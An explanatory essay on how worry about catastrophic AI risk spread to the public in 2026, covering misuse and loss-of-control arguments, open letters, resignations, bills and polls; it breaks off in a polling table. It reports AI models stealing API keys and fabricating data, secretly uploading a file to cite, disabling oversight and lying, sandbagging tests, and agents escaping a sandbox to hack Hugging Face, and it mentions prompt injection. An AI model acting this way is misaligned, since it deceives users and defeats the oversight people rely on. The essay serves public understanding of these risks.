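# How concern about catastrophic AI risk spread beyond researchers, and how non-specialists and the professions are being trained

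## What are non-specialists being warned about?

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence causes harm on the scale of a society or more, such as mass death, a lasting loss of human control or, at the extreme, human extinction. The worry is about as old as computing. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) traces it back to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. For decades it stayed mostly within a small research community, but by late 2026 it had reached national polls, bills, online video and professional conferences. Most of the audience there are non-specialists, people who neither research nor build AI, including experts in other fields.

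Khaleej Times' *Tech expert explains AI risk, what UAE residents should do* (2026) points out that the public easily confuses the different claims grouped under "AI risk". Two of these claims concern catastrophe. One is misuse, in which people deliberately use AI for harm, such as cyberattacks or weapons development. The other is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot reliably correct or stop them. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the February report and co-chairs a UN scientific panel on AI, warned of both in July 2026. He said science cannot guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm "either on its own or due to malicious users", according to The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026).

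### From chatbots to agents

Both warnings became more pressing once developers began to turn chatbots into agents. A chatbot replies to one message at a time, while an AI agent pursues a goal over many steps with limited human direction. The two may use the same model, but for an agent developers add software, called scaffolding, that gives the model a memory and tools such as a browser, a code interpreter or an email account. The model plans, uses a tool, reads the result and revises the plan.

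Travel is the example in Lianhe Zaobao's *AI会否失控毁灭人类？* ("Could AI slip out of control and destroy humanity?"), an explainer from Singapore's Chinese-language daily, and it is worth carrying a little further. Someone needs to fly to a conference. A chatbot suggests flights, and the traveller looks them up, picks one and pays. An agent with the same request might proceed like this:

1. It works out the dates and the budget from the request and the traveller's calendar.
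2. It calls a flight-search tool and reads the results.
3. Every flight costs too much, so it changes the plan and tries the day before.
4. It opens the airline's website, fills in the passport details and pays with a stored card.
5. It emails the hotel to add a night.

The chatbot's user can catch a mistake before acting on it, but if the agent misreads the date in step 1, the traveller may find out only after the agent has spent the money. In step 2, the agent reads web pages, which can contain hidden instructions from strangers that divert it from what its user wants (security researchers call this prompt injection). The possible damage depends on what the agent can access. An assistant that can only read a calendar is much less worrying than one that can spend money or delete files, even if the same model runs both.

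Some failures look different from ordinary mistakes. In September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, described six cases in which its models had done things nobody intended. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports that one model, given a routine request for earnings figures, searched for exposed API keys, which work like passwords between programs, and used them without authorisation. When it still could not retrieve the figures, it made some up and presented them as data from the source. In another case, which OpenAI discovered in May according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, a model correctly answered a question about large lakes. The user wanted a citation, so the model uploaded its own file to the internet to have something to cite, and did not tell the user. OpenAI cautioned that these individual cases do not show how often such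 things happen.

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers and users intend. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes a September passage in which the UN panel distinguishes misalignment from ordinary error. A system that errs because it lacks knowledge or misunderstands a request usually improves as it becomes more competent, but one that pursues the wrong goal can get worse, because better planning helps it reach that goal. The expectation that the technology will improve is therefore less reassuring about misalignment than about ordinary errors. A more capable version of the model in the earnings case, for example, might have invented more convincing figures.

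### Misuse, link by link

Four things have to be true for misuse to end in catastrophe. There is good evidence for the early ones but little or none for the last ones.

1. A model has to possess a dangerous skill. This much is established. In a contest that DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran on real software, one AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted, with no human help. Models can also supply expert-level laboratory instructions relevant to biological weapons, as Bengio and colleagues report.
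2. Someone with bad intentions has to get at the skill. In cybercrime this already happens. Criminal groups and attackers with links to states use general-purpose AI, and in November 2025 one developer reported that an attacker had automated 80–90% of the effort in an intrusion. Companies train their models to refuse such requests, but users can sometimes get round a refusal by rephrasing or by splitting the request into small steps. Where a developer releases a model for anyone to download, people can remove the safeguards altogether.
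3. The AI's help has to make a real difference to what the attacker achieves. Here the evidence is much thinner. CrowdStrike, a security company with defences to sell, told Khaleej Times that in 2025 intruders took 29 minutes on average to spread from their first foothold into the rest of an organisation. That is fast, but nobody has shown how far AI explains the trend in attacks overall. In biology, several developers added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that a new model would help a novice build a weapon. Failing to rule something out is weaker than showing it, and a would-be attacker still has to obtain materials and make them work.
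4. The harm has to reach the scale of a society. No misuse of AI has done this. Whether it could depends partly on defenders, who can use the same tools to find and repair flaws first, and on measures such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

### Loss of control, link by link

This warning applies even if no user is malicious. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions: a system is capable of undermining human control, it tends to use that capability, and people deploy it where it has the opportunity. For a catastrophe to follow, people must also fail to stop the system, and the damage must become very large or permanent.

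1. Training leaves a model with a goal its developers did not intend. Researchers have seen this repeatedly. Developers cannot write a goal directly into a modern model. They reward good outputs, and the reward only approximates what they want. In one experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct without making the answers more correct. In another, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.
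2. The model can pursue the goal over many steps and evade oversight. Researchers have seen this in part. In laboratory tests with an instruction to reach a goal "at all costs", models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. Other models scored lower than usual on tests after learning that high scores would restrict their deployment. These were contrived settings, and Bengio and colleagues judged in February that models showing such behaviour typically failed in basic ways or got caught.
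3. Somebody puts the system where it can do damage. This happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. No human directed the individual steps, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. That also overtakes part of the February report, whose evidence ends in December 2025 and which knew of no real-world cyberattack that AI had carried out from start to finish.
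4. People cannot stop it. OpenAI did stop its agents. The panel's point is that this success gives no assurance about agents that are more capable and better at hiding what they do.
5. The system gains enough power to do irreversible harm. This is conjecture. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency and now a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, argues that the July incident followed almost the same arc as an attempted takeover would. Even he names two escalations it lacked: the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome, and they had no ambition to take over fully (Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, give the argument).

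Many versions of the warning add that AI systems could design better AI systems, speeding up progress until it outruns human supervision. This would lead to superintelligence, AI that exceeds human ability across most intellectual tasks. Anthropic, another leading developer, says its Claude model wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, but fully autonomous self-improvement has not happened, according to Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules*.

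Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) reject the misalignment reading of the July incident. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, they argue that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI presented a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery and sidelined the established law of corporate liability. The panel concedes much of this. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), it says the "immediate lesson" is that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked. The two readings are partly compatible, since poor network security explains how the agents got out but not why they looked for a way out. Tucker and colleagues still have a fair point about remedies, because a company can be negligent whatever its model was doing.

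The phrase "loss of control" also causes confusion because people use it differently. In their February report, Bengio and colleagues use it only for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and they found that current systems lacked the capabilities needed for this. The UN panel uses it for any situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said in November 2026 that "significant loss of control events" are already happening, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. He was talking about events like the one in July, so his statement doesn't necessarily contradict the February report, but listeners who think he meant the severe kind will believe it does.

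### Where the experts part ways

Bengio and colleagues report that experts disagree about how likely severe harms are. Some find outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible, while others find them implausible, either because they think AI will never acquire the necessary capabilities or because they expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. The disagreement stems from different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them. The report doesn't include a count of how many experts hold each view, so it can't support a claim that most expect catastrophe or that most dismiss it.

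Insiders give personal estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe, which they call "p(doom)", but there is no scientific way to determine this chance, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains. Some people use the term to mean literal extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover at about even if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can. The UN panel considered the July incident but declined to give any probability or date.

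Even if everyone agreed on the odds of catastrophe, some would still disagree about how to act under uncertainty, and technical expertise does not settle that. The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* quotes Beth Barnes, who heads METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. She has argued that getting AI's benefits sooner would not justify even a 1% chance of takeover. Someone who shares her estimate of the risk could still object to slowing a technology of great economic and scientific value because of a speculative scenario.

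### Two meanings of "AI safety"

For many researchers, "AI safety" means preventing catastrophe. *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (Hendrycks, 2024), a textbook with a free course, devotes much of its space to malicious use, "rogue AI" and races between developers. In ordinary speech and much product regulation, the phrase covers everyday harms, such as a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, a hiring tool that discriminates, or an app that leaks private data.

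Official documents mix the two meanings. The UN panel's first report, in July 2026, listed harms to users' mental health in the same sentence as the difficulty of controlling the technology, as The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI* shows. The International AI Safety Report kept its title but moved from one meaning towards the other. Its 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact. The 2026 edition dropped these topics to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI, though it kept reliability and the effects on jobs.

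Polls about AI safety can be misread because the phrase covers different dangers. A parent who tells a pollster that AI safety worries her may be thinking of deepfakes at her child's school, so a campaigner who counts her as afraid of extinction may be misreading her answer. A sceptic who attributes all public concern to science fiction also makes a mistake, because some people are complaining about fraud that has already happened.

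Course catalogues can also use "AI safety" for very different subjects. One course may teach staff to check a chatbot's answers and keep client data out of it, which is closer to AI literacy, the knowledge needed to use AI sensibly and recognise its limits. Another may be about whether humans can keep control of superintelligence. Someone who finishes the first course may never have encountered the arguments in the second, though the certificates could look much alike.

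### What a professional body is

Lawyers, doctors, actuaries and engineers mostly encounter new demands on their competence through a professional body, an organisation that represents, and sometimes licenses or disciplines, the members of an occupation. These bodies typically control entry through examinations and supervised experience, write a code of conduct, and hear complaints, with penalties that range from a reprimand to expulsion. They also set continuing professional development (CPD), the training that qualified members take, often as a condition of practice. US lawyers call it continuing legal education, and most states require it.

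The force of any of this depends on whether members can leave the organisation and keep working. Doctors can resign from the British Medical Association, a voluntary society and trade union, and still practise, but they cannot lawfully practise medicine in the United Kingdom without a licence from the General Medical Council, the profession's regulator. Similarly, American lawyers can ignore the American Bar Association but need admission from a state. Some organisations, such as the UK's Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, both represent their members and discipline them.

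A voluntary society can publish guidance on AI, put the subject on a conference programme or lobby a legislature, but its members can ignore the guidance, whereas a regulator can make a course compulsory and bar people from practising. Neither has much direct authority over the people who build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, because most countries don't require a licence to write software. Professional bodies do have authority over their own members' work with AI, such as when a doctor relies on a system's output, an actuary prices the risk of its failure or an engineer signs off a plant that runs on it.

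## How did the warnings reach people outside research?

In the first years after ChatGPT appeared, researchers who feared a catastrophe often addressed the public through open letters. The Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published the best-known one, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, in March 2023. The signatories asked every AI developer to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, but none did. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement. Its signatories wanted the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, although none had signed the pause letter.

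Few people read an open letter. Most hear of it from a news story about who signed, and they take the letter seriously because the signatories understand the technology or have something to lose by criticising it. The reasoning behind the warning tends not to reach them. The extinction statement contained no argument, probability or remedy, so people who disagreed about the remedy could all sign it, but it did not explain to newspaper readers how software could kill everyone. Signing also doesn't reliably predict what a signatory will do next. Elon Musk signed the pause letter and announced his own AI company, xAI, four months later.

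Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the one-sentence statement but saw no point in a pause at the time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explains that the models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so developers would have had little to study in the extra months. He compares studying those models to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria.

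In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute gathered a much broader list of signatories, who this time wanted a ban on developing superintelligence until there is wide scientific agreement that it can be safe and controllable, and strong public support for it, according to Diario TI's *Team Human reúne a creadores de YouTube para pedir límites* (2026), a Spanish-language report. *'Protect what's human'* (Combs, 2026) names Prince Harry, Richard Branson, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice and two well-known figures of the American right, Glenn Beck and Steve Bannon. Few of these people could explain how developers train a model, but they help a campaign because almost any reader can find someone on the list whom they already trust, and neither US party can easily dismiss the whole list. The proposal leaves open who would decide that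 scientists agree, and who would enforce the ban until then.

More than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter of July 2026, among them Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). Diario TI counted 1,386 signatories by 6 October. The signatories asked for less than the celebrities had. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately moderating the pace of frontier AI, so an employee could sign without asking anyone to slow down yet. Diario TI warns against adding such lists together, since people who agree that AI needs controls may want quite different ones.

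### A book and an advertising campaign

In September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which supplied the argument that the letters lacked. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky had been making versions of the case for two decades. They argue that because developers cannot write goals directly into a model, a superintelligence would probably end up with goals that are at least slightly wrong. It would then take the resources that people need to live, and people would lose the fight for them. The middle of the book is a fictional story in which this happens. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that governments should stop work toward superintelligence everywhere by treaty.

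The book became a bestseller, but bestsellers reach far fewer people than television bulletins. Its readers spend several hours on the subject and can check each step of the argument themselves. Many more people know only the title, from reviews and podcasts. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would almost certainly cause human extinction. Researchers are divided on the risk, so newcomers who start with this book first encounter a view at one extreme.

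Well-funded campaigners mostly chose a softer message. In February 2026 the Future of Life Institute paid for an $8 million advertising campaign in the US. In one of the 60-second films that Combs describes, the narrator wonders whether children will still grow up with the friends, teachers and first dates that shaped their parents. Another is about the hands that built America. The films promote regulation without explaining how AI might escape control, and viewers who had never heard of alignment could agree with everything in them. Megan Garcia, whose son took his own life after long conversations with a chatbot, endorsed the campaign. In March unions and faith groups joined the institute in endorsing *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026).

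Other groups worked through social media and parliaments. By June 2026, ControlAI, which lobbies for stronger safeguards on advanced AI, said more than 100 UK parliamentarians from several parties supported it, according to IBTimes UK's *From #AISlop to Parliament*. The same article describes a video, viewed more than 300,000 times, in which a humanoid robot told to play a role fires a toy gun at a person. A TikTok edit about non-consensual deepfake images had over 2.2 million likes. Two clips are a tiny sample, but they fit the idea that, before the summer, it was easier to interest people in harms they had already seen than in catastrophe.

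### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July 2026 that someone had broken into its systems. Four days later, OpenAI concluded that a swarm of its own agents had probably done it during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Huamani (2026), in the Associated Press report *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, writes that Anthropic said about a week after OpenAI's announcement that its models had also got out of test environments and into real computer systems, and that both companies paused some of their testing. The story returned to the news on 26 August, when OpenAI and two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their investigations.

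METR (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. The investigators thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

Journalists' accounts of the event differed. Lichtenberg wrote that two OpenAI models escaped a sandbox, the sealed environment in which developers run tests. RMF24's Polish report *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji* says that thousands of agents secretly coordinated a break-in. The two-model account is compatible with METR's count, because one model can run as many agents at once, but "thousands" is too high.

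People could learn about this incident from the news and believe it without accepting a theory about future machines. There was a named victim, and the company responsible had admitted it, which is good evidence that it happened. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, calls it a tangible example of AI doing what would be a crime if a human were involved.

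Short accounts of the break-in conveyed its scale less well. Amodei concedes that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. He fears that a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. When a headline mentions both, readers may not separate the actual break-in from one executive's forecast of a takeover. Tucker and colleagues read the incident as corporate negligence, which also takes longer to explain than "AI escapes".

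The incident was still drawing an audience on 4 November, when scholars met at Harvard Law School to debate what it meant for government (Harvard Law Today, *When AI goes rogue, who should keep it in check?*, 2026).

### One resignation, 150 million views

On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned. He had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He added that people who build AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

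The post spread very fast. Campaigners often cite 153 million views in the first 36 hours, a figure that appears in an opinion article at Common Dreams, a progressive US news site. News organisations reported totals of similar size. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gave more than 115 million views on 9 September, and Forlini, writing for Fortune on the afternoon of 10 September, gave more than 150 million. By then about two days had passed, so 36 hours may be slightly too short. Huamani wrote that the posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight, which is a much stronger claim because X counts views, and one person can account for several.

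Others had resigned with similar warnings. Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma left a safety post at Anthropic and said that "the world is in peril", according to The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Safety Head Abandons Tech for Poetry, Warns of Global Crises*.

| Resignation post | Date | Views |
|---|---|---|
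| Jan Leike, OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million (Lichtenberg) |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | February 2026 | About 1 million in 48 hours (Lichtenberg); more than 7 million (The Deep Dive) |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | September 2026 | More than 150 million in about two days (Forlini) |

The two figures for Sharma are hard to reconcile unless they date from different times. Even by the higher figure, Coxon's post had more than twenty times as many views.

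Coxon's warning spread beyond X almost at once. He had spoken to the Wall Street Journal, and he then appeared on CNN and Fox News. The investor Bill Ackman called the post worrying, and the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang said people were taking bigger risks than most of them realised, according to TRT Haber's *Yapay zeka şirketi Anthropic araştırmacısı Coxon'un istifası yankı uyandırdı* (2026), a report from Turkey's state broadcaster. The singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take him seriously. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* mocked him, though mocking coverage can also bring a warning to new readers. Forlini noticed that the concern had spread when a friend who covers the arts for a local newsroom asked her group chat about "the impending AI apocalypse" and what to do about it.

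Insiders are convincing partly because of their access and partly because of what they give up. Coxon told Axios that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. He still owns equity in OpenAI, however.

Coxon's post offered little evidence, however. In the same interview he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but feared it would have to cut corners in future. That is much milder than "neither company is acting responsibly". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, gives a fairer summary of his argument than most people will have seen. Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure it is under, not fake. He said that researchers who see the hazards carry on because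 they expect a rival to move faster if they stop, and he thought private companies should not be making this decision alone.

Axios called Coxon a whistleblower in a headline, but Ian Krietzberg, a journalist at Puck, pointed out that he hadn't revealed any confidential information about either company. Forlini would have liked him to provide documents, examples or a proposed law. Coxon addressed his main appeal to other AI researchers, so nearly everyone who read it learned of a terrible danger without being told what they could do about it.

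### "Greater than 10%"

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was correct. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote, and he estimated the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He said he thought Anthropic was trying its best, but that it did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" do so. Two colleagues, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also backed Coxon's account. Marks added that more senior employees tend to be more concerned.

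This probably did more for Coxon's credibility than anything in his own post. A company can dismiss the claims of a junior researcher who has just quit, but Hubinger still worked there and was responsible for working on the problem in question. Hubinger's number is still a personal estimate, like any p(doom), and he gave no calculation for it.

Journalists made small changes as they passed these statements on. Stanciuc paraphrased "not clearly on track" as "not on a path to finding one". Coxon had written of "the end of the decade", which is about 2030, while Hubinger's decade runs to 2036. TRT Haber gave Coxon's date as within ten years. These changes are minor, but people who read later retellings get a slightly different warning, and the hedges are usually dropped first.

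### A chief executive asks to slow down

Amodei had already published a 38-page warning in January 2026 that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In a much shorter essay on 12 September, four days after Coxon's post, he proposed that companies improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, which had made progress drastically faster since about the summer, and that the Hugging Face incident had shown him what a misaligned swarm could do.

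Amodei set out three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the sort of ongoing access an employee has, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this could be legally difficult, so governments would have to help.
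3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify that the other complies.

Sam Altman of OpenAI soon agreed and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Musk did too, but he then suggested a rather different policy. He said that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold back new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

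An essay like this is read mainly by politicians, investors, journalists and other executives. The rest of the public hears that the head of an AI company wants to slow AI down. People believe it because he seems to be arguing against his own commercial interest, although some readers took it for marketing ahead of Anthropic's share sale and others found it far too timid, as Alberto observes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. People who hear only the headline could easily miss how limited the request was, since Amodei wrote that training would continue and that progress would still seem fast. The opinion article at Common Dreams nevertheless says he called for "a global slowdown", which describes what he hoped for in the third step much better than what he had committed to.

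Amodei (2026) returned to the subject in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposes that legislation require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI systems building their own successors), and pacing of the frontier. He still considers stopping or pausing AI both infeasible and undesirable, although many of the people who shared his September essay wanted AI stopped or paused.

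### Lawmakers and the Security Council

On 8 September, the day of Coxon's post, Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* on bills in the United States and the United Kingdom to ban superintelligence, so politicians must have been working on them before his post could have influenced anyone. The response grew louder after the post. Within about 48 hours, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell". Lichtenberg reports that in Britain a former Treasury minister wanted a multinational treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models.

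Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the American bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on 3 September, according to an opinion article at Common Dreams, or unveiled it on 23 September, according to a news report on the same site. They may have announced it first and released the details later. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds human performance across most domains, or any AI that "has sufficient capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity". The second part could apply to a system that is poor at most things but extremely good at designing pathogens. The bill would permanently ban such systems and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set safety rules. Companies that broke the ban could be forced to close, and individual developers could face up to 20 years in prison.

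Other members of Congress wanted to regulate frontier models without banning anything. On 23 July, a week after Hugging Face's disclosure, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had proposed the Frontier Act. It would make the largest developers publish information, accept independent evaluation and report serious incidents promptly. Cruz, the Senate majority leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were planning a bill that would give developers a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. The Speaker of the House had sent members home to campaign for the midterm elections, although more than 100 Democrats urged him to keep them in Washington. According to the same Common Dreams article, Congress was unlikely to consider any of the bills before January 2027.

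A bill can spread a warning even if it never passes. Reporters cover it as politics, opponents have to respond, and supporters of a party hear about the danger from someone they voted for. But voters may then judge the danger by their opinion of the politician. They may also misunderstand what the bill would ban. On 22 September President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", and that US government documents would use "super intelligence" for AI in general. A voter who hears that Sanders wants to ban superintelligence may now think he wants to ban chatbots.

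AI was a major subject at the UN all that week. Aguirre (2026) gives the sequence of events in *Statement*, though he heads the Future of Life Institute and is a campaigner, not a neutral observer. On Monday the UN's scientific panel said that existing safeguards were unravelling, and 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. On Wednesday 23 September Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue briefed the Security Council. Delangue runs Hugging Face, which had been attacked in July by agents from another speaker's company. All three called for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents.

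Few people watch a Security Council session, so its effect on the public is indirect. A foreign minister who has sat through one may speak differently at home, and news editors who distrust viral posts regard the UN as a safe source. This session produced no binding decision. Even Aguirre, who welcomed the speeches, complained that they contained few practical solutions. He wanted licensing, criminal liability for executives and a halt to recursive self-improvement.

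### YouTube

Team Human, which launched on 3 October, tries to reach people who read none of this. Its founders, Mario Joos, Oliver Gilpin and Drew Spartz, recruited online creators, including the science presenter Mark Rober, the animated channel Kurzgesagt and The Infographics Show. Several of them published videos and asked their followers to sign a statement calling for "a global slowdown through international agreements".

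Audiences trust the creators personally. Someone who has watched a presenter explain physics since school may listen to that presenter on AI, whereas they would overlook a letter from 1,000 engineers. Unlike Coxon, the creators also ask their audience to do something simple. On the campaign's website, Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, visitors enter their name and postcode, which the organisers use to send the signature to their representative. The Center for AI Safety has promised to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels.

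The campaign advertises more than 300 million subscribers, but Diario TI points out that this figure adds up subscriptions across channels. Someone who follows five of the creators is counted five times, and subscribing to a channel does not imply support for the campaign. The creators were not paid to join, but the Center for AI Safety separately sponsors videos on AI safety, which creators are supposed to label. Sponsorship may therefore have prompted some creators to cover the subject.

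Team Human's page also groups scams, deepfakes, copied artists and surveillance with the possibility that AI could end humanity. That gives most visitors at least one reason to sign, but a lawmaker who receives the names can't tell why each person signed. The organisers make more precise proposals. They want governments to monitor specialised chips, restrict when and how companies build advanced systems, and set up an international inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

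The Center for AI Safety tried to reach musicians and Hollywood at the same time. It ran a songwriting contest with $25,000 in prizes, and from 6 to 8 October it co-hosted a retreat in Los Angeles for actors, creators and media executives, according to its press release. The winning song is about what people lose when machines make the art, and the third-place song is about loss of control.

In November, on the same weekend as a March Against AI Extinction in London, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that humanity could lose control of self-improving AI. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, pointed out that Wang had not said Meta would slow down, or that governments should make it do so. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein said there is no risk that superintelligence is coming, and that the danger comes from the people who control the software. Common Dreams quotes both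 replies.

### Which channel did most?

Coxon's post drew by far the most attention. It is harder to explain why it spread when Leike's and Sharma's had not, but the strongest candidate is the Hugging Face incident. Coxon cited the break-in as grounds for hoping that governments would regulate, Amodei gave it as one of his two reasons for changing his mind, and the UN panel built its September warning around it. Without it, all of them would have had a weaker case to put to an audience that wanted an example of something actually going wrong.

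That argument is about what persuaded the speakers, and their listeners may have had other reasons. Lichtenberg gives more weight to data centres, the buildings that house AI hardware. Public opinion turned against them in February and March 2026, mainly over local concerns such as electricity bills. Opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter. In Lichtenberg's account, millions of people already resented the industry by September and were ready to believe the worst of it. They would have had little interest in alignment until Coxon gave them a reason to care.

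Luck may also explain the size of Coxon's audience. Lichtenberg draws on what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an "availability cascade". People find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, so they repeat it, and others hear it more often. Something arbitrary can start a cascade, such as an early share from a large account. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence that he was right, and only weak evidence that his wording or his sacrifice attracted it.

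Too much changed between February and September for Sharma and Coxon to serve as a natural experiment, even though both left the same company in the same year and posted on the same platform. By September, the incident had happened, Anthropic had admitted to break-ins of its own, and data centres had become unpopular. Their messages also differed. Sharma wrote about several crises and about values, while Coxon wrote that AI could kill everyone by a stated date. A serving head of alignment science backed Coxon the next day.

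Looking more closely at the dates doesn't help either, because so much happened within a single week. On Sunday 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published his own call for a coordinated slowdown and for governments to intervene. On Tuesday, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, as RMF24 notes. Coxon's post and the article about the bills appeared the same day. Hubinger replied on Wednesday, and Amodei's essay appeared on Saturday. Polls taken before and after that week could not separate the effects of these events on public opinion.

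The events were also connected. Editors gave Coxon airtime partly because the summer's break-ins had made the subject news. But such links are easy to get wrong. Lichtenberg places the July staff letter after the sandbox escape, which makes it look like a reaction, but the reasons Diario TI found in the letter are the automation of AI research and competitive pressure on companies and countries.

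To get better evidence, researchers would have to measure separately how many people a channel reached and how much it changed their minds. They could show randomly chosen groups a news report on the break-in, Coxon's post or a Team Human video and compare the groups' views some weeks later. A survey could ask people where they first heard the warning, although such memories are unreliable. Researchers could also look for places where newspapers covered the July incident heavily but Coxon very little. Until someone does this work, the most defensible conclusion is that Coxon's post reached the most people and that the incident gave the later speakers their best evidence. Nobody yet knows how much of the growth in concern either of them caused.

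## What does the public now believe?

Four pollsters asked Americans about AI in the weeks after Coxon's post and Amodei's essay. Public First, a London firm, surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico on 13–15 September 2026, and Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports the results. YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults on 16–18 September for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*. Ipsos surveyed 1,277 adults for Reuters in the four days to 20 September, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Quinnipiac University in Connecticut surveyed 1,202 adults and published the results on 30 September in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

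| Poll | What people judged | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Politico | The risk that advanced AI eventually destroys humanity | Almost certain 17%, significant 20%, moderate 26% |
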